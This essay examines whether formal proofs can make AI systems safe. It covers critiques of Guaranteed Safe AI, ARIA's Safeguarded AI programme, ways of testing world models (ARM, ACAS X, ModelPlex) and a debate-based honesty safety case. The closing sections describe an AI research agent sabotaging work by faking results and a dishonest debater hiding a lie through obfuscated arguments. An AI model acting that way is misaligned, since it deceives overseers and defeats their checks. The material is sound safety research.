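Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs work on systems of symbols with fully stated rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software was free of certain kinds of internal bugs. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, eliminating every software fault would lower the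 chance of failure from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, had earlier proposed that such machines should make only DNA proved safe for humans. Dickson replied that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a whole human body, perhaps over years. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single, unusually simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start the simulation would also be missing. Scientists at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and that map took up 1.4 petabytes. Human behaviour is no easier to predict. The developers of a chatbot, for example, cannot know whether someone will put its answer in a private email or a political speech.

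Omohundro answered that physicists have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, away from black holes and the early universe. Dalrymple and colleagues say something similar, but concede in a footnote that even a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic. Toxicity depends on facts about human cells that people have to discover by observation, so the reply about physics does little to answer the objection about the DNA machine.

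Dickson's objection is much weaker in a closed domain, where people wrote the rules themselves. The Guaranteed Safe AI paper gives the example of an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification is that the Rust program does the same as the C program and lacks certain security flaws. The world model covers only the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. A language designer can write out the rules of Rust in full, which nobody can do for the human immune system. Dickson also thinks verifying code is worthwhile.

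But whether a domain is closed depends on the property being proved as well as the technology. One of Dickson's readers pointed out that programmers can hope to prove that their program behaves as intended, but not that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Proving the second claim would require a model of every server the program might contact.

### Hatfield-Dodds: the problem has only moved

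Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, made a different objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Even if developers can write a world model and prove that an AI system is safe in it, they still have to convince people that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen. As for the DNA machine, biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proposal would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

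Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated some of this. They write that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A model does make some of them explicit, such as the figure of 4 in the insulin model, which a reviewer can see and dispute. But it can also contain assumptions that nobody noticed they were making, as the row-hammer attacks showed.

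Their second reply is that the AI systems people fear most could carry out complicated plans reliably, and if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, accurate world models must be possible. This seems to prove less than they need. An AI with a harmful plan only has to predict the results of that plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the gatekeeper might let through. People must also be able to check the model used in the proof, but the AI's own knowledge of the world may be impossible to inspect.

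Moving a problem can still be worthwhile if it becomes easier to check. In the translation example, a reviewer can examine a short definition of "does the same" and the rules of the two languages instead of comparing thousands of lines of C and Rust. In the DNA example, the proof makes the reviewer's job harder, because they must now judge whether a general model of human biology is right rather than whether one sequence is dangerous.

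Hatfield-Dodds also argued that the numbers inside a large neural network are far beyond what verification tools can handle. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, largely agreed but replied that the proofs would be about the AI's outputs, not its internal numbers.

### Can a model be safe without being accurate?

Ammann replied to both critics in 2025. The core of the reply is that a world model does not have to predict exactly what will happen. It can be a sound overapproximation, which allows everything that can really happen and perhaps much that cannot. If *R* is the set of things that can really happen and *M* is the set that the model allows, then

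if *R* ⊆ *M*, and nothing in *M* is harmful, then nothing in *R* is harmful.

Aviation's draft rules included the same requirement under the name "conservative representation". The insulin model meets it. A unit of insulin may lower one patient's glucose by 1.8 and another's by 3.1, and the proof holds for both because neither figure is above 4. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people's behaviour similarly. The model would list a range of things a person might do, without assigning them probabilities, and the proof would have to hold for all of them.

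This answers Dickson's demand for complete rules, but someone still has to establish that *R* ⊆ *M*. If hard exercise makes a patient so sensitive that one unit lowers glucose by 5, the model is false because its range is too narrow. A dose of 2 units would then take the patient from 12 to 2, which is dangerously low. The developers could raise the model's maximum fall per unit to 8, but then the gatekeeper would allow only 1 unit at a glucose of 12, which may be too little. Exercise can also lower glucose without any insulin. If the model allowed for a fall of any size from any cause, no dose would be provably safe, not even zero.

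Cautious assumptions have little downside for the translated program. The developers can assume that an attacker may send any input, and a well-written program can handle that.

Ammann also sketched how overapproximation might work for DNA. Scientists could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a human body. They would model each protein the virus can make with each protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair lets the virus in. Ammann admitted that this test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and that it is beyond current abilities.

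This is a far smaller task than the one Dickson described, but the argument has a gap. Dickson had mentioned that someone could also do harm by using a gene-editing tool to insert a DNA sequence directly into human cells. A model of how viruses get into cells leaves out this danger and overestimates another. To prove that the DNA is safe using this model, scientists would also have to claim that they had thought of every route to harm, and that claim is informal.

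A gap between the model and the world is more serious when the AI system is capable. If the system searches through many plans for one that the gatekeeper will accept, it may find one that passes only because the model is wrong. Ammann suggests also asking for a proof that the solution is the only one possible. The AI could then only give that solution or refuse, which leaves it almost no room to choose something harmful. This might work for a problem with a single right answer, but choosing a patient's dose is usually not such a problem, because several doses are safe.

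### Building systems so that they can be proved safe

Omohundro's main defence is that engineers can design new systems so that proof is possible, and do not have to prove things about existing ones. Omohundro said that a biosafety board would list the sequences a DNA machine may make, and engineers would prove that it makes no others. The plan had never been to work out automatically which sequences are safe.

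That is much more plausible, and it works the same way as the insulin cap. The theorem would be about the machine, while the claim that the listed sequences are harmless would rest on the board's judgment. It would still be useful, because a criminal or a rogue AI system could not get the machine to make smallpox. As Dickson pointed out, buyers would also need to know that the machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof. Ammann thinks cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware could help with this.

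Engineers can also make the proof easier by adding a simple backup. In one design that Ammann describes, an advanced controller runs the system while a cautious one stands by. It is enough to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety, and to switch to it when this can't be shown, so nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is always safe. The insulin system could not rely on this alone, because a backup cannot remove insulin that the pump has already delivered.

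Designing for proof works best in closed domains, because programmers can choose the structure of their code but the makers of a chatbot cannot redesign its users. Ammann accepts this limit, saying that Guaranteed Safe AI suits problems that scientists understand well, such as running electricity grids and supply chains, but not chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation.

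### Hatfield-Dodds's rejoinder

Hatfield-Dodds had attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted and had been offered co-authorship. In a short answer to Ammann, he complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, and about the dangers of powerful AI in general when asked why it matters. He did not believe that anyone could produce overapproximations that were both sound and useful, or specify and verify nontrivial safety properties. He liked the idea of monitoring a deployed system for signs that its model is wrong, but thought a real guarantee would make this pointless. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

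The guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and monitoring is a way to check that it is, so the complaint about monitoring doesn't show a fault in the mathematics. But it is reasonable to object to the word "guaranteed", which suggests something unconditional.

The point about shifting domains is harder to answer. Ammann replies that narrow applications can still reduce the danger from powerful AI, for example by making power stations and water systems much harder to hack. That is a good reason to do the work, but it concerns defending the world against AI systems, and the original paper also promised assurance about the AI systems themselves.

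As for a demonstration, one defender replied that less than a year had passed since the paper appeared, and that projects funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) should serve as tests.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

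The plan has since changed several times. ARIA had intended to fund a dedicated machine-learning team from the start of 2026 to develop AI systems that could use its tools, but it stopped selecting one. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025). Ordinary AI models were improving faster than he had expected, so he thought most of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose no team.

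ARIA then cancelled a planned round of funding for "cyber-physical" applications, in which software controls something physical. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme was meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI to the public than general-purpose chat. That plan relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

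In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and makes cybersecurity the first application. Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. Hatfield-Dodds had made a similar point about moving the problem, but Ammann treats it as a task for the programme, which is funding ways for people to find hidden assumptions and unexpected consequences in a specification.

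The same month, ARIA offered £20 million for cybersecurity work. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), limits the task to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. ARIA argues that engineers can in principle describe all such attacks, and so prove that none will succeed. The call excludes tricking staff, misconfigured systems, tampering with suppliers and physical side channels, such as the radiation that revealed the keys in Infineon's chips. ARIA cites an estimate that pure cyber accounts for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

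ARIA also acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that assumptions in the trusted base may fail. Teams therefore work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. HACMS, an earlier American programme, provides some precedent for success. Its formally verified software withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter with a crew.

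By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones, and was still accepting proposals. Some of the programme's mathematicians are still working on the original problem, although several of their projects have closed. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes their goal as creating languages in which people can soundly overapproximate many kinds of real system.

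ARIA's stated reasons for the changes were the speed of AI progress, the urgency of cyber defence and the poor prospects for international agreement. It did not report that a team had tried to model something like human biology and found it impossible, so the changes are not evidence that world models fail in open domains. They do count against the original strategy, because a gatekeeper cannot restrain an AI system that anyone can download and run without one.

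The history does not support the more ambitious idea either. ARIA has moved to the kind of domain where the critics already expected proofs to work. Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk that he was broadly in favour of using AI to write verified software, but did not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. A firewall that survives every attack would show that AI has made proofs easier to produce, but would not settle the dispute about open domains.

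A supply chain would be a better test because it includes factories, lorries and people, who can change their minds. ARIA let its existing cyber-physical projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. The project's team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in these chains, built mathematical models of how the chains operate, and started working with companies to try out the models.

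## How can the assumptions beneath a proof be tested?

A model of a supply chain or a patient may be wrong, and no proof assistant can detect that, so people have to compare the model with the world. How they can do it depends on what each assumption is about. The insulin system has at least four kinds:

| What the assumption is about | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Software and hardware | The processor runs the code as written | Give the model and the device the same inputs and compare the results |
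| Physical surroundings | One unit of insulin lowers blood glucose by at most 4 | Measure it, choose a cautious limit, and watch for violations during use |
| The distribution of inputs | Future patients will resemble those in the trials | Sample from actual use, and sample again when the use changes |
| People and adversaries | Nobody tampers with the pump | Work out the worst they could do, and pay people to try it |

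Murray and van Oorschot sort assumptions by whether anybody can make them true. For example, seL4's proofs about information leaks assume that the kernel does not pass on interrupts from devices, and whoever installs seL4 can make this true by turning interrupt delivery off. But the installer cannot make the memory chips behave as specified or limit what an attacker can do. Murray and van Oorschot also warn that researchers may be tempted to assume a weaker attacker, because they can always make a proof easier that way.

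### Running the model beside the real thing

Assumptions about hardware are the easiest to test, because engineers can run the hardware as often as they like. In conformance testing, they give a model and the real system the same inputs and look for differences. Fox and Myreen, in *A Trustworthy Monadic Formalization of the ARMv7 Instruction Set Architecture*, did this for a formal model of the ARM processors common in mobile devices. The official manual is more than 2,000 pages long and the model about 6,500 lines, so they could not hope to find every mistake by reading. They connected a proof assistant to circuit boards with three different ARM processors:

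1. A program picks an instruction at random, and the proof assistant derives a theorem about what that instruction does in the model. If the model labels the instruction "unpredictable", the program skips it.
2. Fox and Myreen install the instruction on a board.
3. The program picks random values for the registers that the instruction uses. It often includes values such as zero, which are likely to expose mistakes.
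4. The board runs the instruction and sends back the results.
5. The program puts the same values into the theorem and logs any difference.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 with new values, at about five tests per second.

In one logged failure, the processor returned a negative number, FF800000 in hexadecimal, and the model returned a positive one, 00800000. This happened because Fox and Myreen had misread the manual and left out a step that preserves the sign. The tests exposed several more mistakes in the model, and the project also uncovered bugs in a widely used assembler.

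The weak point is step 1, because the model itself determines which instructions to skip. ARM's manual labels some instructions "unpredictable" so that chip designers can handle them as they wish. Fox and Myreen's model wrongly put some ordinary shift instructions in this group, so the tests skipped them and missed another mistake in how the model decoded them. Fox and Myreen also could not test instructions reserved for the operating system, or fully test those that programs use to take turns with shared memory.

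Murray and van Oorschot found a different gap in the model. Where the manual says a result is "unknown" and may vary from moment to moment, the model always gives the same unspecified value. Someone could therefore prove that an instruction always produces the same result when on a real chip it may not. But they think this probably does no harm to the published proofs that rely on the model, which are about keeping programs apart.

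*Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a later five-year project at Arm, the company that designs these processors, to turn its manuals into specifications that a computer can run. These included the operating-system features that Fox and Myreen could not test. Arm compared the specifications with its test suites, its simulators and the designs of five unreleased processors, and found bugs in all of these as well as in the specifications. Using several sources makes it less likely that they all contain the same mistake. The specifications still left out the rules for how several processors share memory. Sammler and colleagues (2022) write in *Islaris* that researchers have since automatically derived a formal model from Arm's internal one that is complete enough to start an operating system.

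### ACAS X

Researchers can't test another aircraft's pilot as thoroughly as a chip, but they can overapproximate the pilot's behavior by using a model that allows everything the pilot might plausibly do. An instructive example is ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to prevent mid-air collisions. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X gives its own aircraft's pilot an "advisory", such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "do not climb". It looks up the advisory in a large table of scores, which a computer optimized to make collisions unlikely without alerting pilots too often.

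The table was too large and irregular for a direct proof. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, proved something simpler and compared the table with it:

1. They modelled two aircraft flying in straight lines. Only the pilot with ACAS X changes anything, and only the rate of climb or descent. After a delay, the pilot accelerates up or down by at least a quarter of gravity until the aircraft complies with the advisory.
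2. For each advisory, they wrote a formula for its safe region. This is the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory never comes within both 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft.
3. They used a proof assistant called KeYmaera to prove that if every advisory is in its safe region when ACAS X gives it, the aircraft in the model never come that close.
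4. They checked the table's advisory against the formula at all 648,591,384,375 points in the table.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level and straight at each other at the same height, closing at 1,000 feet per second, and ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. A pilot who reacts at once but climbs as gently as the model allows takes about 5.55 seconds to gain 100 feet. In that time the aircraft close by 5,550 feet. They must still be more than 500 feet apart at the end of it, so the advisory is safe if they start more than about 6,050 feet apart.

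Now suppose the pilot takes three seconds to react. In the worst case the model allows, the pilot spends those seconds accelerating downwards at a third of gravity. Gaining 100 feet then takes about 17 seconds, and the safe distance grows to about 17,600 feet. The theorem now covers many more pilots, but it can no longer show that the advisory is safe at a distance of 10,000 feet, even though a pilot who flew level for those three seconds would have time to climb.

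With a three-second delay, the table's advisory failed the check at about 15 billion points (2.3%) where another advisory would have passed. Jeannin and colleagues list the remaining 97.7% as "safe or unresolvable", which includes points where no advisory passes, so that figure doesn't measure safety. A later version of the study, by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, counts the two groups separately. It checks single advisories only at the roughly 196 billion points where ACAS X had not already given the pilot an instruction. At about 15 billion of these, the table's advisory failed although a better one existed, and at another 10 to 13 billion no advisory passed. The table's advisory was provably safe in the model at the remaining points, about 86% of the total.

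Some of the failures were real problems. In one, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending equally fast. If both continued, they would cross altitudes about ten seconds before they met horizontally. But the table's advice to the first pilot is not to climb, and if the pilot levels off, the aircraft pass within 67 feet of each other about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and ACAS X's developers began to correct them. The developers had independently found a similar case by simulation, so this example is not evidence that only a proof could have exposed the problem.

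Most of the other failures arose because the first model was conservative. In it, the pilot follows one advisory forever, whereas ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed for a follow-up advisory, the number of failures fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. This required a more complicated model and a harder proof, but it let the developers concentrate on situations that a later advisory might not resolve.

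Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table and "not a verification". In flight, ACAS X blends the scores from neighbouring points in the table, and the advisory with the best blended score can be one that is not the best at any of those points. The comparison also assumed perfect sensors and left out corrections that ACAS X makes after consulting the table, for example near the ground.

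The assumption of straight flight was a more serious limitation, since the other pilot may also try to get out of the way and turn in the wrong direction. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treat the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may make the worst possible move. They prove that the first pilot can still avoid a collision if the other aircraft's acceleration stays below a limit. Without that limit, no such proof is possible, because a more agile aircraft could always catch a less agile one. The proof replaces the assumption about what the other pilot will do with one about the other aircraft's capabilities, which engineers can look up.

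The safe regions do not depend on how a system chooses its advisories, so researchers have also used them to check neural networks. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports that a network's "do not climb" and "do not descend" advisories were provably safe. But in one situation, the network issued an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute when the pilot was already under instructions to climb. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer proved similar networks safe within limits on how the aircraft move, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed those limits.

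### Monitoring the system during use

However cautious a limit is, the world may exceed it after release. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a way to turn a proved model into checks that run while the system operates. Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. If *x* is the current level, *m* is the maximum, and the controller sets the flow *f* at least once every *T* seconds, the model allows only flows with

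*f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*T*

so that the tank cannot overflow before the next decision. Take a tank that holds 100 litres and contains 95, with a decision at least every 10 seconds. The highest flow allowed is 0.5 litres per second. ModelPlex derives three checks:

- **Controller monitor:** This rejects any flow that the model does not allow, such as 0.8.
- **Model monitor:** This compares the tank with the model's prediction. After 10 seconds at 0.4 litres per second, the tank should contain 99 litres. If the sensor shows 97, there may be a leak, or the sensor may be faulty. In practice, this check has to tolerate small differences.
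- **Prediction monitor:** This allows for a flow that differs slightly from the one the controller chose. If the error could be 0.1 litres per second, a flow of 0.5 could bring the tank to 101 litres, so the monitor rejects it.

If any check fails, a simple fallback controller that Mitsch and Platzer have proved safe in the model takes over. A check that only looked for an overflow would detect it too late to prevent it. ModelPlex derives the conditions by proof, which avoids the mistakes people easily make when writing such checks by hand. Jeannin and colleagues suggested a similar monitor for ACAS X that replaces any advisory outside its safe region with a safe one where necessary.

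The guarantee still holds only if the real system stays within some known distance of the model. If the water could rise by any amount between two readings, no monitor could react in time. The sensors also have to measure the relevant quantities. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that sensors can only partly observe.

The insulin model from the previous section would make a poor monitor. In that model, 2 units of insulin cannot lower a patient's glucose from 12 to below 4. If exercise had made a patient more sensitive to insulin, the first reading to contradict the model would be one below 4, which is already too low. A more useful model would also include a limit on how fast glucose can fall. The pump could then detect an unusually steep fall while glucose was still at 9, stop delivering insulin and alert the patient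 to eat something sugary.

### How many trials are enough?

Some assumptions concern how often something happens, such as the chance *ε* that a world model fails at any given step. Suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability *p* of failure, and that the trials are independent. The probability that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they do all succeed, testers can reject any value of *p* that would have made this less than 5% likely:

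(1 − *p*)ⁿ < 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) < ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the testers can reject every *p* above roughly 3/*n*. For example, 300 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. This means that if the rate were higher than 1 in 100, a run of 300 trials without failures would have had less than a 5% chance of happening, which is different from a reviewer being 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 100.

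For a rate of one in a million, 3/*n* has to equal 1/1,000,000, so the testers need three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

An insulin pump that sets a dose every five minutes would need about 28 years to make three million decisions. A thousand pumps could do it in ten days, but those decisions would not be independent, since one long run by a patient affects a whole series of them. If the developers count each patient's day as one trial, a thousand patients would need more than eight years to support a rate of one in a million per day.

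Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that establishing the reliability of life-critical software statistically would take far too much testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that people can scientifically justify only fairly modest levels of reliability.

A proof helps here because it can cover inputs that nobody has time to try, but developers still need trials if the proof depends on an assumption that only observation can support. In the previous section, a pump needed an *ε* of one in a million to have at least a 90% chance of a year without a violation. If the developers have no other evidence for that *ε*, they need to observe three million independent steps in which the model holds, however good the proof is.

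### Attackers, changed conditions and missing variables

The 3/*n* rule gives no protection against an adversary. Suppose one input in a billion breaks an assumption. Three million random trials have only a 0.3% chance of including such an input, but an attacker who finds one can send it every time. Testers can search for bad inputs as an attacker would, but they cannot infer a failure rate from finding none, because a better attacker may succeed. Where a physical limit exists, it is safer to let the adversary in the formal model do anything within it, as Cleaveland and colleagues did.

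Tests also go out of date. Reid warns that proofs based on older Arm specifications may not hold for newer processors, because Arm sometimes removes instructions or changes what they do. Some instructions that are well defined on Arm's main processors are unpredictable on its microcontrollers, so engineers can't reuse a proof without checking which chip it is for. The ACAS X researchers prepared for changes by leaving quantities such as the pilot's delay as symbols in their formulas. They can put in a new value without a new proof, but they have to repeat the comparison with the table, which took about eight days on a computer cluster.

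Variables missing from the model are the hardest to find, because a test usually compares only what the model describes. In November 2012, researchers finished proving that seL4 stops programs from passing information to one another through stored data. They cautioned that the proof did not cover any part of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month, as Murray and van Oorschot recount, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the processor for which they had verified seL4. The processor keeps a record of whether a program has reserved a piece of memory, which the model left out because the kernel did not use it. The kernel did not clear this record when it switched programs, so one program could use it to signal to another.

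The seL4 researchers then used proofs about Fox and Myreen's more detailed model of the processor to search for other leaks of this kind. Comparing a model with one that other people built for a different purpose is a good way to find what is missing. But Fox and Myreen could not fully test some of the instructions in their model, including one involved in the leak.

Unexplained variation can also point to a missing variable. If the same dose lowers the same patient's glucose by 2 on Monday and by 5 on Tuesday, the developers should find out what was different on Tuesday before raising the limit to 5.

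### World models learned from data

A person wrote each of the models above and can point to its assumptions. AI developers increasingly train world models on data instead, particularly for robots and self-driving cars. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that such a model may predict well and still be poor evidence for a safety case. Its assumptions and operating limits are usually implicit. It may also learn that two things are correlated without learning what would happen if somebody changed one of them. For example, a model might learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor, but a safety engineer needs to know how the danger changes as visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades.

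The same problem could arise with insulin. Doctors give larger doses to patients whose glucose is hard to control, so in hospital records, large doses may be followed by high glucose. A model trained on those records could predict new records accurately and still imply that extra insulin is harmless. A conformance test against more records from the same hospital would not expose the mistake. The developers would need data from trials in which something other than the patient's condition determined the dose.

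The 3/*n* rule is similarly limited, because three million correct predictions about doses that doctors chose are weak evidence about doses that an AI system would choose, especially if the system uses the learned model to look for unusual doses. Testers should therefore sample from the actions that the AI system proposes, and sample again whenever the system changes.

Zou proposes "structural causal world models", which would represent causes and operating limits explicitly, but reports no tests of them. The work on ACAS X suggests a more modest approach. Trained neural networks chose the advisories, but the researchers checked these networks against safe regions from a simple hand-written model, whose limits a pilot or an engineer could dispute. Developers could similarly use a learned model of a patient to suggest doses, while the proof relies only on a cautious limit that doctors have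 measured.

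## How would proofs and experiments combine in an argument that an AI system is honest?

It is hard to measure whether an AI system is honest, especially if it does work that people cannot easily check. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might still argue that such a system is honest. The researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, call their sketch the first to use theory about training, rather than test results, as its central evidence.

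In this scenario, an AI company uses an AI agent to do AI research. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, and after perhaps 12 hours it sends back something like a research paper, replacing one or two weeks of human labour. The developers then reset the data centre. A second copy of the system, which advises researchers but cannot run code, would need a separate argument.

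Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so an innocent mistake counts as dishonest. Under this definition, a paper full of true but misleading statements might pass as honest. They acknowledge the problem of misleading statements and are working on other methods to address it.

### Training by debate

Developers often train an AI system by rewarding answers that a judge approves of. If the system knows more than the judge, it may learn to be persuasive instead of correct. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. One AI system answers a question, another argues against the answer, and a judge picks the winner, which gets the reward. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

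A hard question may need an argument too long for any judge to read, so the debaters narrow the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to a single call to a software library, and then to which version of the library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

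This works only if the opponent can find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can prevent that with an "obfuscated argument". Suppose a huge number *x* is the product of two primes, and a debater claims that *x* is prime. The debater splits the numbers from 2 to √*x* into ten ranges and claims none of them contains a factor of *x*. A quick test shows both debaters that *x* is not prime, so they know one of the ten claims is false. But the test does not reveal the factor, and finding it could take longer than anyone has. The opponent can only pick a range at random, which will be the wrong one nine times out of ten, so after a few more rounds of splitting the lie almost always survives.

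### The prover-estimator theorem

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The debaters are a prover called Alice and an estimator called Bob.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the claim into *q* subclaims that together support it.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim.
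4. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the original claim was too high or too low. Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities bear this out and loses if they point the other way.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. After *d* levels, a human judge checks the last subclaim directly, and Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob was.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. In the example of the prime, Bob can say that *x* is almost certainly not prime and that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If she cannot find the factor either, she gains nothing on average by guessing, so the lie has no benefit.

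An honest Alice needs protection too, because Bob could spread small doubts over many true subclaims. Stability limits their combined effect on the main claim. The argument is *ρ*-stable if an error of at most *e* in Bob's probability for each subclaim leads to an error of at most *ρe* in the probability for the main claim.

A claim that a new training method works might rest on nine experiments, at least five of which must be sound. Bob can then overturn it only by doubting five at once, so *ρ* is 9/5, or 1.8, and errors of 5% on every experiment change the conclusion by at most 9%. If the claim instead rests on nine steps that must all be right, *ρ* is 9, and the same errors can change the conclusion by up to 45%.

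The stakes grow by a factor of *ρ* each round, from 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) at the start to 1 at the end. With the nine experiments and one level of subclaims, they are about 0.31, 0.56 and 1. Suppose the method does work, and Alice says so. If Bob agrees, Alice earns 0.31. If Bob dishonestly gives the claim a 40% chance, Alice's first reward falls to 0.12, but Bob then has two bad options:

- Bob can admit that the experiments are sound. That contradicts the 40%, and Alice gains 0.56 × 0.6, or 0.33.
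- Bob can keep the story consistent. Bob then has to be off by at least 0.6/1.8, or a third, on some experiment. Alice picks that one, the judge finds it sound, and Alice gains at least 0.33.

Either way, Alice ends up with at least 0.46, so Bob would have done better to be honest.

Write *R* for 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), the reward for honesty. The theorem has two halves:

- **Completeness:** If Alice knows the answer to the question and to every subclaim, and the argument is *ρ*-stable, an honest Alice earns at least *R* on average, however Bob plays.
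- **Soundness:** For every strategy that Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that keeps Alice's average reward below P(Alice is correct) × *R* + *η*. Bob can make *η* as small as necessary by using more computation. This half does not need stability.

Together they limit how often Alice is wrong once training reaches an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than a small amount *α* by changing strategy. Suppose Alice lacks the necessary knowledge on at most a fraction *ε* of questions, and stability fails on at most another *ε*. An honest Alice would then earn at least (1 − 2*ε*)*R*. An Alice that is wrong on a fraction *γ* of questions earns at most about (1 − *γ*)*R*. If the first figure were much higher than the second, Alice would gain by becoming honest, so at equilibrium

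*γ* ≤ 2*ε* + (*η* + 2*α*)/*R*

If *η* is *εR* and *α* is below *εR*, Alice's error rate on questions is below 5*ε*. For *ε* = 1%, it is below 5%.

However, *R* can be tiny. With three levels of arguments like the nine experiments, *R* is about 0.095, so for *ε* = 1%, training has to get within about 0.001 of a perfect equilibrium. With three levels of nine-step chains, *R* is 1/6,561, and training has to get within about 1.5 millionths for the same *ε*. The theorem still holds, but no developer could expect to train that precisely.

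Bob's role is also less practical than it looks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe his effort as comparable to Alice's, but their upper limit on it contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which is about 134 million for nine subclaims (*q* = 9). This counts as efficient in complexity theory because the factor does not grow with the length of the question, and Bob may need much less effort in practice. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, nobody could run the method that the proof uses to construct Bob's strategy, because every step uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but not how to train one.

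Two more conditions are easy to overlook. First, an answer is correct under the theorem if it agrees with what human judgment would support after a full check, so people's systematic mistakes count as correct. Second, Bob must be able to consult Alice's strategy at every step. Irving has explained that the debaters should therefore be the same model or similar ones, since a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

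Buhl and colleagues published their sketch in May 2025, before the proof it relied on came out in June. According to a footnote in a July 2026 version of the proof paper, the main theorem of the earlier preprint contained an error. The formulas above follow the corrected version. Its acknowledgements credit the proof assistant Lean with exposing gaps in the second author's understanding of earlier proofs. A developer who had cited the 2025 theorem in a real safety case would have relied on a flawed result in one of the parts that looked most secure.

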